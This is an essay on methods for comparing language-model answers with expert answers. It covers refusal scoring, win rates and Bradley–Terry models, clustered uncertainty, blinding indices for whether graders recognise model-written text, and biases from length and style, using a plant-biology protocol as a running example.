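How to score refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A laboratory choosing an assistant should count them as losses, because a refusal gives the user no help. An evaluator assessing hazard should not, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked but is little evidence of what the model could write if someone got around it. Excluding refused questions is also an incomplete solution, because they are likely to be the most sensitive ones, and the win rate then describes an easier or more harmless set. The best remedy is to test a version of the model without the safeguards, as OpenAI did with the experts in its 2024 study. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active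 during a test. The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, because the table shows that the same model can lose to experts or beat them comfortably depending on the rule.

### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Graders can score each protocol separately instead of choosing between two. The evaluator can then check whether each protocol meets a minimum standard, and can test a later model without paying anyone to reread the human answers.

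Separate scoring can mislead because graders use scales differently. If a strict biologist scores most of the experts' protocols and a lenient one scores most of the model's, the model will look better than it is. Someone who compares two protocols side by side is equally strict with both. Bao and colleagues got some of this benefit from separate scores. Their scientists rated ideas from 1 to 9, and the team turned the ratings into pairs by comparing only ratings from the same person and discarding ties.

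To convert scores to verdicts, evaluators must decide how small a difference counts as a tie. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of methods for grading long-form answers, set this threshold so that automated scores produced about the same share of ties as human judges did. With a threshold of half a point, scores of 7.2 and 6.9 would be a tie.

Evaluators who keep the scores can still make use of the model and the experts having answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one score from the other on each question and averaging the differences. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so subtracting cancels much of the variation. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be in an unpaired comparison.

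### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula for a win rate is:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The model gets one point for a win, half a point for a tie and nothing for a loss. The win rate is its average points per comparison. If the model and the experts are equally good, the win rate is 50%, regardless of how many ties there are.

Other papers count ties differently. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts a tie as a full success. *Sage* excludes ties and reports the share of the remaining comparisons that a method wins. The choice affects the score. The smaller version of Asai and colleagues' system won 50.8% of its comparisons with human answers, tied 12.3% and lost 36.9%. Its win rate is therefore 51% if only wins count, 57% if ties count as half, 58% if ties are excluded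 and 63% if ties count as wins.

Counting ties as wins raises the score that indicates equal quality above 50%. If 20% of comparisons end in ties, two equally good authors would each score 60%. Patwardhan and colleagues' best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, so the professionals' work won outright in the other 52.4%.

A win rate is enough for comparing one model with one group of experts. With several models, and with pairs that nobody has compared directly, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each competitor a number for its strength and uses those numbers to predict the result of any pairing. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

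P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a, which turns any strength into a positive number. A's chance of winning is its positive number divided by the sum of both. Equal strengths give 50%, and only the difference between the strengths matters, so evaluators can set one to zero. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the observed verdicts.

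Suppose the experts' strength is 0 and a model's is 0.405. Since exp(0) is 1 and exp(0.405) is about 1.5, the model should beat the experts 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%, of the time. If a newer model beats this one 60% of the time, its strength is 0.81, and exp(0.81) is about 2.25. The newer model should then beat the experts 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of the time, even though no biologist has compared their answers. This prediction assumes a single number can describe how good each author is. It will fail if the newer model improved only in ways that matter when graders compare it with the older one, such as fixing a shared formatting fault that no expert makes.

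The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, so evaluators usually count each one as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that give ties their own probability. In both, ties become more likely as the two sides get closer in strength. That is reasonable when two good protocols differ only slightly, but a biologist might also call a tie because neither protocol would work or because the question was too easy to show which writer was better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) challenges the common practice of treating a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong.

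### Why a thousand comparisons can hold little information

A win rate of 60% from 1,000 independent comparisons would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The actual margin is usually wider, because evaluators have few questions and collect many verdicts on each, so the comparisons are rarely independent. For example, if the model's petunia protocol puts the gene in the wrong part of the cell, nearly every biologist who reads it will prefer the expert's, and verdicts after the first few will add almost no information.

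The design effect measures this loss. It comes from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies it to model evaluation. The formula is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of comparisons per question, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. ρ is 0 if those verdicts are no more alike than verdicts on different questions, and 1 if everyone always agrees about a given question. Dividing the total number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

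Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the 1,000 comparisons cover 20 questions, so m is 50. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and the effective sample size is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93. The margin of error on the 60% win rate grows from about 3 percentage points to about 10. The model's true win rate could then be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the evaluator can barely rule out that the model is only as good as the experts.

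Even that margin is a little too narrow. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, which here means 50 questions. With only 11 to 20 clusters, according to the paper, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. A common adjustment for having only 20 questions widens the margin in the example to nearly 11 points, so the interval includes 50%.

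Hiring more graders hardly helps. Doubling the verdicts to 2,000 on the same 20 questions raises the effective sample only from 93 to 96, and it can never exceed 100, the number of questions divided by ρ. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 200 questions, with five verdicts on each, raises it to about 556 and cuts the margin of error to about 4 points. The extra questions are expensive because each needs its own expert answer. *GDPval* is well designed by this measure. It made nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which would be worth about 760 independent comparisons if ρ were again 0.2.

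The correction multiplies the margin by about 3.3 in the invented example, and it can be about as large with real data. Miller studied a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error, which determines the margin, about three times as large as in the ordinary calculation.

For repeated answers to one question, Miller proposes averaging the scores within each question, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. The petunia evaluator would have 20 win rates, one per question, and treat them as 20 observations. The software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole clusters at random and measures how much the result varies. *Position* (2025) argues against the usual margins when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and instead offers a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

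Comparisons can also be clustered by grader. If the same five biologists make all 1,000 comparisons, their shared preferences affect every question, and adding more questions will not average them out. Rankings can also inflate the apparent number of independent comparisons. A grader who puts three protocols in order has implicitly judged three pairs, but *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for user-interface design, cautions that pairs inferred from an ordering are not new independent votes.

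### What a win rate hides

A narrow win and a large win each count as one win. In the invented scores below, graders rate five pairs of protocols from 0 to 10, and a protocol that scores below 6 would not work in the laboratory. The fifth question is the petunia task, where the model puts the resistance gene in the cell nucleus, so pollen would spread the trait.

| Question | Model's score | Expert's score | Better answer | Which would work? |
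|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Model | Neither |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Model | Neither |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | Model | Both |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | Model | Both |
| 5 (petunia) | 1 | 9 | Expert | Expert's only |
| Average or total | 5.4 | 6.2 | Model wins 4 of 5 | Model's 2, expert's 3 |

The model has a win rate of 80%, but its average score is lower than the expert's and fewer of its protocols would work. This can happen because a win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so four wins by one point each count for more than one loss by eight.

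Recording how strongly graders prefer an answer recovers some of the lost information. The judge in *Sage* chooses from five verdicts ranging from "much worse" to "much better". Bao and colleagues trained a model to predict scientists' preferences using a version of Bradley–Terry that accounts for the gap between two ratings. Neither method shows whether the better answer is good enough, since a protocol can be much better than a very bad one and still fail.

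An answer that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5's losing work to a second set of professionals to rate. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the second professional thought the model's work was better than the human version. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. They did not have the winning answers checked in the same way, so nobody knows how many of those beat poor human work. Graders of biology protocols could settle both points by also judging whether a competent person could follow each protocol and get the intended result.

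An overall verdict can also hide opposite results on different dimensions. The smaller system that Asai and colleagues tested won more comparisons than it lost. It scored 0.7 points above the human authors for coverage, but 0.3 points below them for organisation and 0.4 points below them for relevance, so averaging the three scores would have shown almost no difference.

Results can also reverse between subjects. In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts preferred the model's answers 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24.4% in history, where the questions and human answers were longest. The overall figure of 61.8% gives all seven fields equal weight. Weighting every judgement equally would lower it to about 54%, or 78 wins in 145 comparisons, because the three historians made 45 of the judgements. In a biology evaluation, a combined score could hide an equally large difference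 between questions about planning an experiment and questions about rescuing one that has gone wrong. Separate win rates would show the difference, but each would rest on fewer questions and have a wider margin of error.

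## Can graders tell which answers a model wrote?

Graders may recognise a model's answers from the way it writes, even when the authors' names are hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines with those of physicians at a German university hospital. They deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair and labelled the answers A and B. Three doctors then chose the better answer in each pair and guessed which one the model had written. Two of them identified the model's answer all 70 times, and the third missed it once.

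The same doctors, who were also among the paper's authors, preferred the physicians' answer in 97% to 100% of pairs. The model, GPT-3.5, made obvious mistakes, such as describing a brand of insulin as a painkiller. But the doctors may also have marked its answers down because they knew a model had written them. Krichevsky and colleagues concede that their graders were unblinded in practice, and their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

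### What gives a model away

Length is the most obvious cue. ChatGPT's median answer in that study had 186 words and the physicians' had 77. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, which used patients' questions about eye care, the chatbot's median was 129 words and the ophthalmologists' was 77.5. A word limit only partly solves the problem. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, asked three models for abstracts of 230 to 250 words, and 35 of the 45 were too long. The models' abstracts still varied less in length, from 241 to 377 words, than the published abstracts of the same papers, which ranged from 135 to 572. A very short or very long text could therefore point to a human author.

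Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied other cues in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half of them written by models, and to explain each guess about authorship. Readers who often used chatbots for writing mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. These readers had learned that models overuse words such as "crucial" and "testament" and often list exactly three items. They also knew that models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so they took a mistake as a sign of a human writer. Readers with little experience of chatbots thought grammatical mistakes pointed to a model, and they tended to attribute any neutral tone to a model too.

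Models also vary their sentences less than people do. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, used software to measure variation in sentence length and structure. Abstracts from a ChatGPT-based tool varied less than human-written ones. Headings, bullet points and bold type can also reveal that a model wrote an answer.

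First-hand detail is probably the hardest cue to remove from laboratory protocols. The urologists who judged Hack and colleagues' abstracts suspected a model when an abstract had generic wording and lacked concrete clinical detail. In *Doctor AI?*, a clinician who picked out the model's answer to four of five questions noticed language that clinicians don't use and unnecessary information. A plant biologist's petunia protocol might mention that leaf pieces in her laboratory turn brown unless she changes the medium early, and it might misspell "chloroplast". An evaluator can correct the spelling without changing the science. Cutting the remark about the leaves would hide the author better, but it would also remove some of the practical knowledge that the evaluator paid for.

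Each of these cues can mislead. One of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. That reader identified only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which often used both, and none of the articles that o1-pro wrote when instructed to avoid the usual signs of model writing. People also write "delve" and "crucial", and when experienced readers mistook a human-written article for a model's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary.

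### How often graders guess right

Graders' accuracy in published studies ranges from about 50%, which is chance when a model wrote half of the texts, to almost 100%. Familiarity with models explains part of this range. In Russell and colleagues' first round, five people who often used chatbots for writing identified 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and mistook 3.3% of the human articles for model-written ones. Four people without that experience identified 56.7% and misjudged about half of the human articles, but they were nearly as confident. Over five rounds with 300 articles, including attempts to disguise the model's style, the majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong once.

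Knowing the subject seems to help much less. In *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026), one model extracted the facts from existing medical reports and a second, Microsoft's Phi-4, wrote new reports from those facts. Four physicians and five trainees each read 100 reports in English and French, half written by people and half by Phi-4, with the formatting removed. They classified 60% correctly, slightly better than chance. A program trained on the same kind of reports classified 98% correctly, so the wording still differed in ways the medical readers did not use.

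Rouhizadeh and colleagues regard 60% as an upper limit, because the nine graders also rated the quality of reports for the same study and may have learned to recognize the model's style. They also point to a bias that would lower the figure, since the human reports were published cases and edited transcripts, which are more polished than everyday hospital notes and so closer to a model's prose.

Hack and colleagues got similar results with newer models. Eight urologists read 60 abstracts of 15 studies. Each study had its original, human-written abstract and one by each of three models. Excluding the few "unsure" responses, the urologists recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the models' abstracts. They recognised 56.8% of those by GPT-5.5, 50.9% of those by Gemini 3 Flash and 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confident urologists were no more accurate than hesitant ones.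 The eight also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so a majority vote would have helped far less than it did for Russell and colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues ran the test closest to biology. Eight senior researchers read 30 papers from *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry*, then judged which abstracts a ChatGPT-based tool had written. They were right 93% of the time. Cheng and colleagues describe them as experts in scientific writing and publishing, so they may not have been biologists, and none of them judged a laboratory protocol. The tool was also weak by current standards. The researchers rated its abstracts 4.7 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.1 for the published ones.

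Older models were sometimes harder to spot. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, from 2023, reviewers identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated. The amount of text also matters. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, four of 13 specialists recognised a generated abstract on a subject they knew less well, and nine did once they had also read the introduction and references. Long-form answers give graders far more evidence than an abstract does, so blinding may be less reliable for protocols than the urologists' near-chance results suggest.

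### A blinding index for the guesses

A percentage of correct guesses is hard to interpret when graders may also answer "don't know". Clinical researchers face the same problem when they ask patients whether they received a drug or a placebo. One of their solutions is Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare with two alternatives. For texts from one source, the formula is:

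blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, "don't know" included

The index is 1 if every guess is correct and −1 if every guess is wrong. It is 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, as they would by chance.

Suppose biologists give 100 responses about protocols that a model wrote, with 60 correct guesses, 15 wrong guesses and 25 unsure responses. The index is (60 − 15) / 100, or 0.45. Leaving out the unsure responses would give 45 / 75, or 0.60, which overstates how well the biologists recognise the model. If the unsure biologists had tossed a coin instead, they would have added about as many correct guesses as wrong ones, and the index would have stayed near 0.45.

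With 100 independent guesses, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.15. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, so 0.45 exceeds both. But they call these limits ad hoc and prefer that researchers report the index with its margin of error.

The index for one source can mislead when it is reported without the index for the other. Suppose the same biologists also attribute 60 of 100 human protocols to the model, attribute 15 to a person and are unsure about 25. The index for the human protocols is then −0.45. These biologists can't tell the two sources apart, because they tend to suspect a model whichever source they read. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an example from an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, for an index of 1, but so did 19 of the 21 who received a sham version.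 The eye specialists in the 2023 comparison had a milder form of this tendency. They were more likely to attribute the chatbot's answers to AI than the human answers, but they still rated 40% of the human answers as definitely AI-written.

Hack and colleagues' results contain enough detail to calculate the index for each writer:

| Who wrote the abstract | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Blinding index |
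|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 73 | 44 | 3 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 51 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 57 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 69 | 5 | −0.19 |

The urologists answered "human" slightly more often than "AI", which raises the index for human authors and lowers it for models. The index for Claude is negative because they usually mistook its abstracts for human work. Pooling the three models would give −0.01, which looks like guessing and would hide the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5.

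Checks of this kind are uncommon. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most clinical trials do not measure the quality of their blinding at all. The comparisons of model and expert answers that do report a check come mostly from medicine:

- In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, 60 stroke survivors, carers and professionals identified 61% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about stroke.
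- In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants correctly attributed 56.1% of therapists' responses and 51.2% of ChatGPT's.
- In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, assessors struggled to tell a chatbot's short essays from those of medical students.
- In a trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, cardiologists reviewed initial readings by an AI system or a sonographer. The indices were 0.07 and 0.09, so the blinding held.

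Outside medicine, the 21 participants in the comparison of data management plans were also asked to guess the source. *GDPval* acknowledges that graders might have recognised some models. STREAM asks developers to say whether grading was blinded, but a developer who answers yes may only have hidden the labels.

### When to ask for the guess

The index counts correct guesses but does not show how graders made them. Suppose a biologist finds that a petunia protocol puts the resistance gene in the cell nucleus and concludes that a model wrote it, because she thinks no specialist would make that mistake. Her guess could not have biased her verdict on the science, because she reached that verdict first. Another biologist might notice stock phrases in the opening paragraph, guess that a model wrote the answer, and read the rest less charitably. The index would count both guesses as correct, but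 style undid the blinding only in the second case.

The quality gap in Cheng and colleagues' study was so wide that the researchers could have identified many of the generated abstracts by picking the worse ones. Graders can also use quality to identify the model's answers when those are better. If they expect models to be thorough, they may guess that a model wrote the more complete protocol, and the index will rise even if nothing in the style revealed the source.

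Asking graders to guess authorship after their verdict keeps the guess from influencing the verdict, but the guess may only reflect the verdict. Asking for the guess first avoids this, but it makes graders think about authorship while they judge. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers guessed which of two unlabelled texts a person had written and then chose the one they preferred. They guessed at or near chance, yet their preferences were related to their guesses.

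Clinical trials have the same difficulty, since patients who feel better tend to assume they received the real treatment. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* asked patients to guess their treatment at weeks 3 and 7 and to give a reason each time. An evaluator could adapt this with two groups of biologists. One group would skim each protocol for a minute or two, too briefly to check the science, and only guess who wrote it. The other would judge quality, hearing nothing about authorship until every verdict was in, and then guess who wrote each protocol and explain why. If the skimmers guess as well as the careful readers, the model's style is enough to identify it, but if only the careful readers can tell, they are probably working from the content.

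### Does recognition ruin a comparison?

Recognising the author biases the result only if graders score a text differently because they think a model wrote it. Researchers can measure this by showing the same texts to different groups of people with no labels, true labels or swapped labels.

Zhu and colleagues did so with 16,200 judgments of rephrased encyclopaedia entries, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles, and GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 556 people which passage matched each style better. The table shows the share of judgments that favoured the model's text.

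| Experiment | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

In all four rows, people favored the model's text less when they knew its source and more when they thought a person had written it. The gap between true and swapped labels is about 14 percentage points for Haverals and Martin and 32 to 37 points for Zhu and colleagues. Using a model as the judge does not remove the effect of labels. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, a larger gap than among the people in the same study.

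In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 readers rated short stories, and labelling the stories as human or AI made no reliable difference to the ratings. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, stories labelled as AI 4.52 and unlabelled stories 4.37. With so few readers, the study could have missed a modest penalty for the AI label, but it would have been less likely to miss a gap as wide as the one Zhu and colleagues found.

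Graders may prefer a model's answer even when they recognise it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed 100 people pairs of answers to general questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One answer came from a real user and the other directly from a model. People judged the model's answer less human in 93.3% of the 134 comparisons, but chose it as the one they would like or endorse in 60.4%. So in at least 53.7% of the comparisons, they preferred the model's answer even though they judged it less human. They made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. Liking a post is also very different from checking a protocol.

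Graders' suspicions can also affect scores when they are wrong. Silva, Khera and colleagues (2024) ran an essay contest for the medical journal *Stroke*, described in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*. According to Hack and colleagues' summary, reviewers identified the author correctly exactly half the time but were strongly biased against essays they suspected of being AI-written. Such a bias skews the win rate only if graders suspect the model's answers more often than the experts'. If they suspect both equally often, it just makes the scores noisier.

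The label experiments allow a rough estimate of how much graders' suspicions could lower a model's win rate. Suppose that biologists judging pairs of protocols identify the model's protocol in 60% of pairs, mistake it for the expert's in 15% and are unsure in 25%, and that a suspicion has the same effect as a label. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the model lost 7.5 points with true labels and gained 6.2 with swapped labels. Its win rate would therefore fall by 0.60 × 7.5 − 0.15 × 6.2, or about 3.6 points. Using Zhu and colleagues' figures for rephrasing instead gives a fall of about 7 points. A model that would win 55% of comparisons without these suspicions would then win about 51% or 48%, and might seem no better than the experts. A model that would otherwise win 85% would still win easily.

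This estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold. Suspecting that a model wrote an answer probably affects graders less than an explicit label does, and none of these label experiments had specialists judge technical instructions. Specialists may be less swayed by authorship because they have facts to check. A biologist who asks whether a protocol would deliver the gene to the chloroplast should reach the same answer whoever wrote it, while a question about overall quality leaves more room for prejudice. Professional groups may also differ. In the comparison of stroke information, clinicians chose the AI text 34% of the time and researchers 54%, although the two groups may have wanted different things from the text.

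An evaluator can replace these borrowed figures by running a small label-swapping test on its own graders. It could give 40 pairs of harmless protocols to two groups of biologists, one with true labels and one with swapped labels, and explain the deception afterwards. If the two groups choose the same protocols, a high blinding index does little to undermine the main result. If their choices differ widely, the evaluator can estimate roughly how much recognizing the model's answers could have raised or lowered the win rate.

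## How far do length and style sway the scores?

Length and style can affect a score even when graders don't know who wrote an answer. A biologist may prefer one petunia protocol to another because it looks thorough. The evaluator must then work out how much of the model's win rate comes from better biology and how much from longer or more polished writing. Several remedies exist, but each removes some useful content along with the bias or introduces a new distortion.

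### Knowing more or writing more down

In OpenAI's 2024 study of people working with and without GPT-4, participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details and scored slightly higher for completeness. But models tend to produce long output, while people searching the internet do not always record every detail they consider important. OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-4's users had a more complete answer or had only written more of it down.

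When a model's answer is compared with an expert's, the expert may score lower for leaving out details they know. If a plant biologist writes only "sterilise the leaves" and a model names the solution, the soaking time and the number of rinses, the biologist could probably have supplied the same details from memory. An evaluator can check by asking her a few short questions about what she left out. If she answers them correctly, she knew the details and just didn't write them down.

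People often write less than models even when both have the same information. In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, people and three AI systems answered questions about the same set of papers. The people's answers averaged 85 words, while the systems' averages ranged from 187 to 306. The systems sometimes found more information in the same paper.

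Longer answers tended to score higher in one blinded study and slightly lower in another. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, had three orthodontists score answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. Length and total score correlated at 0.75, so differences in length could account statistically for about 56% of the variation in scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest in English, with 4.04 out of 5 against 3.86 and 3.85 for the other two models, but its answers were about twice as long as theirs. After adjustment for length, its lead became a small deficit. In the other study, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (October 2026), longer answers received slightly lower quality ratings (correlation −0.24), and length had almost no relation to accuracy.

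Correlations can't show whether graders liked the extra length or the content it added. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer to separating the two in an experiment with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document was nearly always the longer one. They then generated new versions of the weaker documents, longer than the excellent ones, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. Over 300 comparisons, the excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

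If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent documents would win about 57% of the time at equal length. About two-thirds of their original 20-point lead would be due to length. The estimate is rough because only 12 lawyers took part, and the fall in the win rate could plausibly be from 11 to 41 points. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of the effect may not be bias.

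### How polish can hide mistakes

Specialists may not reliably catch the errors in a thorough-looking answer, and length and style matter more if they don't. Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that they do in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*. They gave four chatbots 40 real cases from a Hong Kong hospital. Six doctors rated the 160 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Three of the doctors were specialists with an average of 19 years' experience, and three were trainees with an average of five.

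The specialists gave higher ratings than the trainees on every criterion. They rated 27.7% of the answers harmless and 24.0% fully factual, compared with 5.6% and 2.7% for the trainees. After examining the ratings, Chiu and colleagues concluded that specialists may overlook contradictory or inaccurate information. An experienced reader might skim a well-organised answer and mentally correct its mistakes, but the study did not test the reasons for the gap. The specialists may also have been right that some flawed suggestions would do no harm in practice. Each group had three doctors, so one unusually lenient or strict person could account for much of the difference. The study included no human-written answers, so it doesn't show that specialists are more lenient towards models than towards colleagues.

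Assertive wording can also make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either confidently or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

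These graders were not specialists, and they judged texts such as news summaries and product descriptions. A plant biologist would catch more errors in a petunia protocol. But she might still penalise a colleague's answer for warning that a step often fails in some varieties, and prefer a model's answer that describes the same step without expressing doubt.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, compared clinicians' preferences between answers with the same clinicians' ratings of those answers. The clinicians chose between answers from different models without knowing the source. In about 5,200 comparisons, they rated the answer they preferred as no more accurate than the other 39% of the time, and as no safer 46% of the time. In most of those cases, they rated the two answers equally accurate or equally safe, so they must have chosen on some other basis. They rated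 the preferred answer as less accurate in only 2.1% of all comparisons and as less safe in only 4.0%.

Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first group surface features, although completeness is part of the substance of medical advice or a laboratory protocol. Because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, an error that the clinician missed because the answer was polished would not show up in either the choice or the ratings.

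### Making the two answers look alike

The simplest remedy is a length limit. Asai and colleagues tried one because their larger system's answers to research questions were 2.4 times as long as the experts'. For 50 questions, they had GPT-4o cut the system's answers to about 333 words, close to the human average. Graders preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with about 77% for the full-length answers in the main study. Length was therefore not the main reason for the system's success. However, graders often said that both the shortened and the human answers needed more detail.

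A length limit can remove details that matter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models leave out when they are told that the user prefers short answers. It counted how many critical items (those the reader needed for a decision) and how many optional items remained. The table shows results for three of the five models, first without the stated preference and then with it.

| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
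|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

The models kept critical items more often than optional ones, but still dropped some critical items. Under a strict length limit, an author could likewise cut the petunia protocol's advice on what to do when no shoots appear. The comparison would then test how well each author condenses a protocol as well as how much they know.

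Evaluators can compare only answers that are already similar in length, which avoids having to cut any. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, selected the three model answers closest in length for each question before asking people to compare them. Matching by length is harder with one model and one expert. If the model nearly always writes more, the remaining pairs will be those in which the expert was unusually thorough or the model unusually brief.

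A common template reduces differences in structure. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals by a model with proposals by specialists in language technology. Both had to fill in the same fields, including the problem, the method, a step-by-step plan and a fallback plan. But a template also prompts authors to cover subjects they would have forgotten. If the petunia template has a heading for failed steps, every author will probably write something under it, and the comparison will no longer show who would have planned for failure unprompted.

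Si and colleagues also had a model rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small check, expert judges then identified the AI proposals only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Rewriting therefore solves much of the recognition problem, but it can also change the content being graded. A model that knows plant biology might improve an expert's protocol by correcting the name of an enzyme she got wrong, or weaken it by deleting her remark about leaf pieces turning brown because it sounds too informal. Si and colleagues guarded against lost content by having one author check every rewritten human proposal against the original.

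Even a faithful rewrite changes how easy a text is to read. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, models rewrote 651 abstracts of surgical trials. The 250-word versions were easier to read by about one US school grade, and the study reports that they kept the scientific content. If graders value clarity, rewriting the answers helps whichever author wrote less clearly, and the win rate no longer reflects the original answers.

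Human editors face a similar trade-off. A biologist will be tempted to fix mistakes, while an editor without biological training may cut a detail that the experiment depends on. Whoever does the rewriting, a second specialist should compare each version with its original and list every change to the science. The evaluator can also have graders judge some of the original pairs to see whether rewriting changes the winner.

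### Scoring claim by claim

An evaluator can have specialists check answers one statement at a time instead of changing the answers. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts highlight the faulty passages in answers by GPT-4 and by Reddit users. For factuality, relevance and completeness, an answer's score was the share of its sentences without an error. Because graders have to point to a specific fault, a confident tone should affect the score less.

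This formula favours long answers in a different way. A 20-sentence protocol with one fatal mistake scores 95%. Adding 40 correct but unnecessary sentences raises the score to 98%, though the experiment still fails. Counting correct sentences instead of taking their share would reward padding even more directly. A rubric can reduce the problem by listing the necessary steps in advance and giving credit only for those, but it may then deny credit to a sound alternative method. Checking each claim separately can also fail to catch steps in the wrong order, since every statement may still be true.

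Raters who score each criterion separately may still let one judgment affect another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a question with an answer to a different one. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although there was no reason to expect their facts to be worse. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the other ratings.

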